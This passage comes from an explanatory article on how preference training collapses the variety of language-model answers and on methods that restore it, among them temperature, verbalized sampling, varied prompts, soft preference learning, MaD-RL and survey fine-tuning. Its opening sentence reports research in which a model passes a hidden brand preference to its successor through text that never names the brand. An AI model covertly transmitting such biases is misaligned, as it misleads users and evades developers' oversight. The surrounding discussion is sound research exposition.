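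That result suggests that a model could pass a slight preference for a brand to its successor through text that never names the brand, at least within one company's line of models. But the second model in that research trained only on the first one's data, with no human text mixed in. The research also covers only a single step from one model to the next, and Xie and Hu suggest investigating whether such traits survive several steps.

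## What restores the original spread of answers?

Sampling at temperature 1 removes the sharpening that decoding adds, but not whatever training built into the model. Higher temperatures garble the text long before they bring back the answers a collapsed model lost. Asking the model to describe the spread of answers and training it on the spread developers want both work better. None of these methods makes a model neutral, because its original probabilities may be biased too.

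### Raising the temperature

In the running example, preference training raises the model's probability of choosing A from 60 percent to 92 percent when 55 percent of raters prefer A. Sampling at temperature 1 therefore produces A 92 percent of the time. Because temperature divides the log-odds, getting back to 60 percent would take a temperature of about 6.

A collapsed model needs a much higher temperature. GPT-4o would have needed a temperature of about 17 to produce the 70 to 30 split that Jang and colleagues requested. At 2, the highest temperature that OpenAI's service accepted, the model would still give the less likely answer only once in about 1,600 requests. No temperature could produce an even split, because temperature divides the log-odds, and dividing a positive number never gives zero. On 13 survey questions, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the average total variation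 distance between GPT-4o's answers and the public's only from 0.479 to 0.463.

The text becomes incoherent long before the temperature reaches 6. Slocum and colleagues asked a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO for two-sentence stories about a doctor. At temperature 1, it kept calling the doctor Amelia. At 1.4, the stories varied more, but one of them turned into non-words and scraps of code mid-sentence.

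A higher temperature does this damage by shifting probability to the many unlikely tokens. Suppose one token has 97 percent of the probability, and 30,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 3 percent equally. At a temperature of 1.4, the unsuitable tokens together get 61 percent. In practice, the unlikely tokens share their probability less evenly, so the effect is usually smaller, but it recurs at every token. The same temperature only reduces a 92 percent preference for one of two brands to 85 percent.

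Truncation allows somewhat higher temperatures. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, responses were almost always incoherent above a temperature of 1.5 without truncation, and above 1.7 with a nucleus cut-off of 0.9. But a cut-off that removes unsuitable tokens will also remove a brand that training has made just as rare.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues introduced verbalized sampling, which changes the prompt instead of the decoding settings. The prompt asks for several answers, usually five, with a probability for each. To get more unusual answers, it can ask only for those with a probability below some threshold, such as 10 percent. Software can then draw one answer at random, using the written probabilities as weights. Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, and that the most typical response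 to a request for a distribution is a varied list.

For poems, stories and jokes, this produced texts 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in meaning as those from a direct request. People also rated how different pairs of texts were, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar. Pairs of jokes averaged 3.01, compared with 1.83 for direct requests. The gain for stories was smaller, from 2.74 to 3.06.

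Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems from the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 at different stages of its training. The base model scored 45.4 percent. After DPO, the score fell to 10.8 percent with direct requests, less than a quarter of the base model's score, and to about 30 percent with verbalized sampling, about two-thirds of the base model's score.

The method generates extra text if the user wants only one answer, and asking for too many answers at once lowers their quality. Smaller models such as GPT-4.1-mini also wrote somewhat worse with the more complicated prompt. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

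Developers could also use verbalized sampling when they generate training text. Zhang and colleagues had two models write sets of 1,000 maths problems and fine-tuned three small models on each set. Problems from direct requests lowered the small models' average accuracy on three maths tests from 32.8 to 30.6 percent, while problems from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1 percent. The experiment covered one round of training, so it does not show whether the benefit lasts in a closed loop.

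### Why the model has to describe the spread

Telling a model to vary its answers hardly helps when it gives them one at a time. Jang and colleagues tested ten prompts on GPT-4o, using five stated distributions. Eight of the prompts asked for one answer at a time, and most of these added help, such as a report of the model's past bias or twenty examples in the right proportions. The average distance from the target ranged from 0.43 to 0.52, with the plain request at 0.52. When the prompt asked for a list of 20 answers or for the probabilities themselves, the distance fell to 0.03.

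One of the failed prompts gave the model a correct procedure. For a 70 to 30 split, it had to write a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was below 0.7. GPT-4o's numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it answered A every time.

Even in the successful lists, GPT-4o put the answers in nearly the same order every time. A program that always took the first answer would therefore keep getting the same one, so the random draw has to happen outside the model.

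Asking a model to describe the spread of answers also helps with opinions. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o how the public would divide on 100 Pew survey questions. Its descriptions differed from the real results by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.46 when they combined the answers of 100 simulated people. Even on the 25 questions that the model described worst, description was more accurate than simulation, at 0.34 against 0.49. Verbalized sampling did about as well as description overall, at 0.23. Description also takes only one request per question, while simulation takes a hundred.

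A distance of 0.22 is still a large error, because 22 percent of the described public would have to switch answers to match the survey. If nobody has surveyed a population, nobody can check the description in advance.

### Varying the order and wording of the question

A simulation that needs a separate answer from each person cannot use a description of the public. For these simulations, Jang and colleagues propose Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, which varies the prompt between requests. Each request randomly combines one of four orders for the answer options, one of three phrasings of the question and one of three positions for the description of the person, giving 36 possible versions. With the same 100 requests per question, the distance from the Pew results fell from 0.46 to 0.36, a reduction of 21 percent.

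The method relies on a collapsed model's favourite answer changing with the prompt. On a subset of 13 questions, varying only the order of the options gave 60 percent of the improvement, and varying only the phrasing gave 56 percent. Changes to spacing, punctuation and opening words gave 13 percent.

Almost any added variety would bring a collapsed model's answers closer to those of a varied public, so the lower distance alone does not show that the new answers are realistic. Jang and colleagues therefore compared simulated Democrats with simulated Republicans. With the varied prompts, the difference between the parties was in the right direction on 19 of 25 questions, up from 16. This is modest evidence that the variation reflects real disagreement. The method cannot recover an answer that the model does not give under any of the 36 versions.

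### Separating variety from the reference model

Users can change a prompt, but only developers can change the training that caused the collapse. The KL penalty in ordinary preference training combines two quantities. One is the entropy of the trained model, which grows as it spreads its probability over more answers. The other is the cross-entropy, which grows as the model writes more answers that the reference model finds unlikely. Soft preference learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives each its own weight and maximises

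average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

Here α is the weight on variety and has nothing to do with the typicality bias that had the same symbol earlier. Setting α equal to β gives ordinary preference training. In general, the optimum for two brands is

log-odds of A after training = (β × log-odds before training + log-odds of rater support) / α

The table gives the resulting lean towards A, in percent, when the reference model starts at 60 and β is 0.1.

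| Raters who prefer A (percent) | α = 0.1 (ordinary training) | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 55 | 52 | 51 |
| 55 | 92 | 77 | 62 | 56 |
| 80 | over 99.99 | 99.9 | 95 | 81 |

With an α of 1, the model comes close to the raters' split, and its original 60 percent has little effect on the result. At that setting, the method restores the spread of opinion among raters, which may differ from the base model's.

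Soft preference learning has the same effect as applying a temperature of α/β to complete answers. This preserves the order of texts by probability, so a garbled story stays less likely than a good one. But flattening the probabilities of whole texts favours options that have many wordings. In the earlier example, the model names B 60 percent of the time and follows it with one of ten equally likely reasons, while A always comes with the same reason. An α/β of 2 would raise B's share to 79 percent, strengthening the original preference.

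Slocum and colleagues compared soft preference learning with DPO on Mistral-7B, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. Soft preference learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine combinations, and it also beat every truncation method in six. Quality still fell at the highest settings, and the best results came from values of α between ordinary training and full proportionality.

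### Rewarding a chosen mix

An entropy term encourages variety but doesn't specify how often each answer should appear. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues at Meta, 2026) lets developers set the proportions. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and software sorts them into categories and compares their shares with a target. Suppose the target is an even split, but 12 of 16 answers name brand A and 4 name brand B. In the simplest version, the reward is the target share minus the actual share, so each A answer gets −0.25 and each B answer gets +0.25. Another version divides the target share by the actual share and subtracts 1. Each A answer then gets −0.33 and each B answer gets +1, which pushes the model more strongly toward the rare answer. Developers can combine either reward with one for correctness.

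The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to solve maths problems in five human languages and programming problems in five programming languages. The original model wrote nearly all its solutions in English or Python, so they first fine-tuned it to use all five of each. Training on correctness alone then undid much of this. The model drifted towards Chinese on one set of maths problems, Spanish on another, and Python for programs.

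With the added reward, the languages stayed close to an even mix. The researchers measured the mismatch by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match and never exceeds 0.69. The typical score on the maths problems was below 0.008. Against an even target, a 60 to 40 split scores 0.005 and an 80 to 20 split scores 0.051. Accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with training that rewarded only correctness, partly because some targets moved the model away from the languages it handles best.

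That penalty should not apply to shoe brands, since neither answer is wrong. Kulkarni and colleagues ran a test closer to this case, in which the model had to name, for example, any one of the five oceans, and the results were worse. When the prompt listed the options, the divergence was between 0.047 and 0.200, depending on the reward and the target. Without the list, as is normal when someone asks for a shoe brand recommendation, it was between 0.141 and 0.429, and at least about a tenth of the answers were not valid options.

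As with GRPO, the method cannot reward an option that never appears in the group. In some runs, a language included in the target fell below 2 percent of answers. Once every answer in a group belongs to one category, they all get the same reward for variety, so nothing restores the missing categories.

### Fine-tuning on many people's answers

Supervised fine-tuning on survey data can also restore variety, even though supervised fine-tuning reduced it in OLMo-2 and Mistral. The difference is probably that survey data contain many people's answers to the same question, rather than one answer per request.

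In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) fine-tuned four small chat models on answers from three large opinion surveys. They measured diversity by the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. For a 60 to 40 split, that chance is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent, and for a 92 to 8 split it is 85 percent. Dividing the model's chance by the chance for people gives a ratio that is 1 when their answers are equally varied and higher when the model's are less varied (mode collapse).

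Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four had ratios within 10 percent of 1 on all three surveys. Smaller datasets could make the ratio worse. For the model that started closest to 1, it rose to 2.2 on one survey before recovering.

A model's answers can also be more varied than people's. Skobelev and colleagues compared the structure of four models' solutions to programming problems with that of solutions people had submitted. Two models produced more varied programs than people did, and two produced less varied ones. The ratio of model to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning on the human programs moved all four ratios towards 1.

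The ratio does not show which answer a model favours. A 60 percent lean towards A and a 60 percent lean towards B both give a 52 percent chance of a match, so a model could score a perfect 1 while leaning the opposite way from the public. Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model which closely matches people's answers must also match their diversity, but the reverse does not follow. Their method also needs thousands of real answers from the right population. Public surveys provide these for many political questions, but developers would have to collect them for most products.

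### When sharpening is useful

When a question has only one right answer, as in arithmetic, a wide spread of answers mostly adds errors. In Slocum and colleagues' maths tests, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

A wider spread of answers helps on hard problems if something can check the answers. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 40 percent and a single wrong answer 60 percent is always wrong under greedy decoding. With eight samples at temperature 1, at least one is correct about 98 percent of the time. On the hardest school maths problems, soft preference learning needed 84 attempts to match DPO's results with 128.

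Sharpening also helps when raters disagree by mistake. Suppose three-quarters of them choose the better of two answers, the rest choose the worse one in error, and the reference model gives both equal probability. A model trained with soft preference learning at an α of 1 would write the worse answer a quarter of the time, while one trained the ordinary way with a β of 0.1 would write it about once in 59,000 answers. The reward does not separate mistakes from differences in taste, so developers have to decide which explains the disagreement before they choose α.

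### Choosing what to restore

Undoing the sharpening returns a model to probabilities that may already be biased. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a distribution over the American states, its written probabilities closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text. A method that recovers such frequencies for brands would favour the ones people write about most, whatever their quality. For political views, a model whose answers followed the document counts reported by Ceron and colleagues would lean left by 63 to 86 percent, even without sharpening.

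Someone has to choose a target for a balanced output, and reasonable targets conflict. If brand A makes 70 percent of sales in a two-brand market, a model that matches the market names it 70 percent of the time, while one that treats both brands equally names it half the time. The model's original rate of 60 percent meets neither target. Equal treatment also depends on which brands are included, because adding a third cuts each share from a half to a third.
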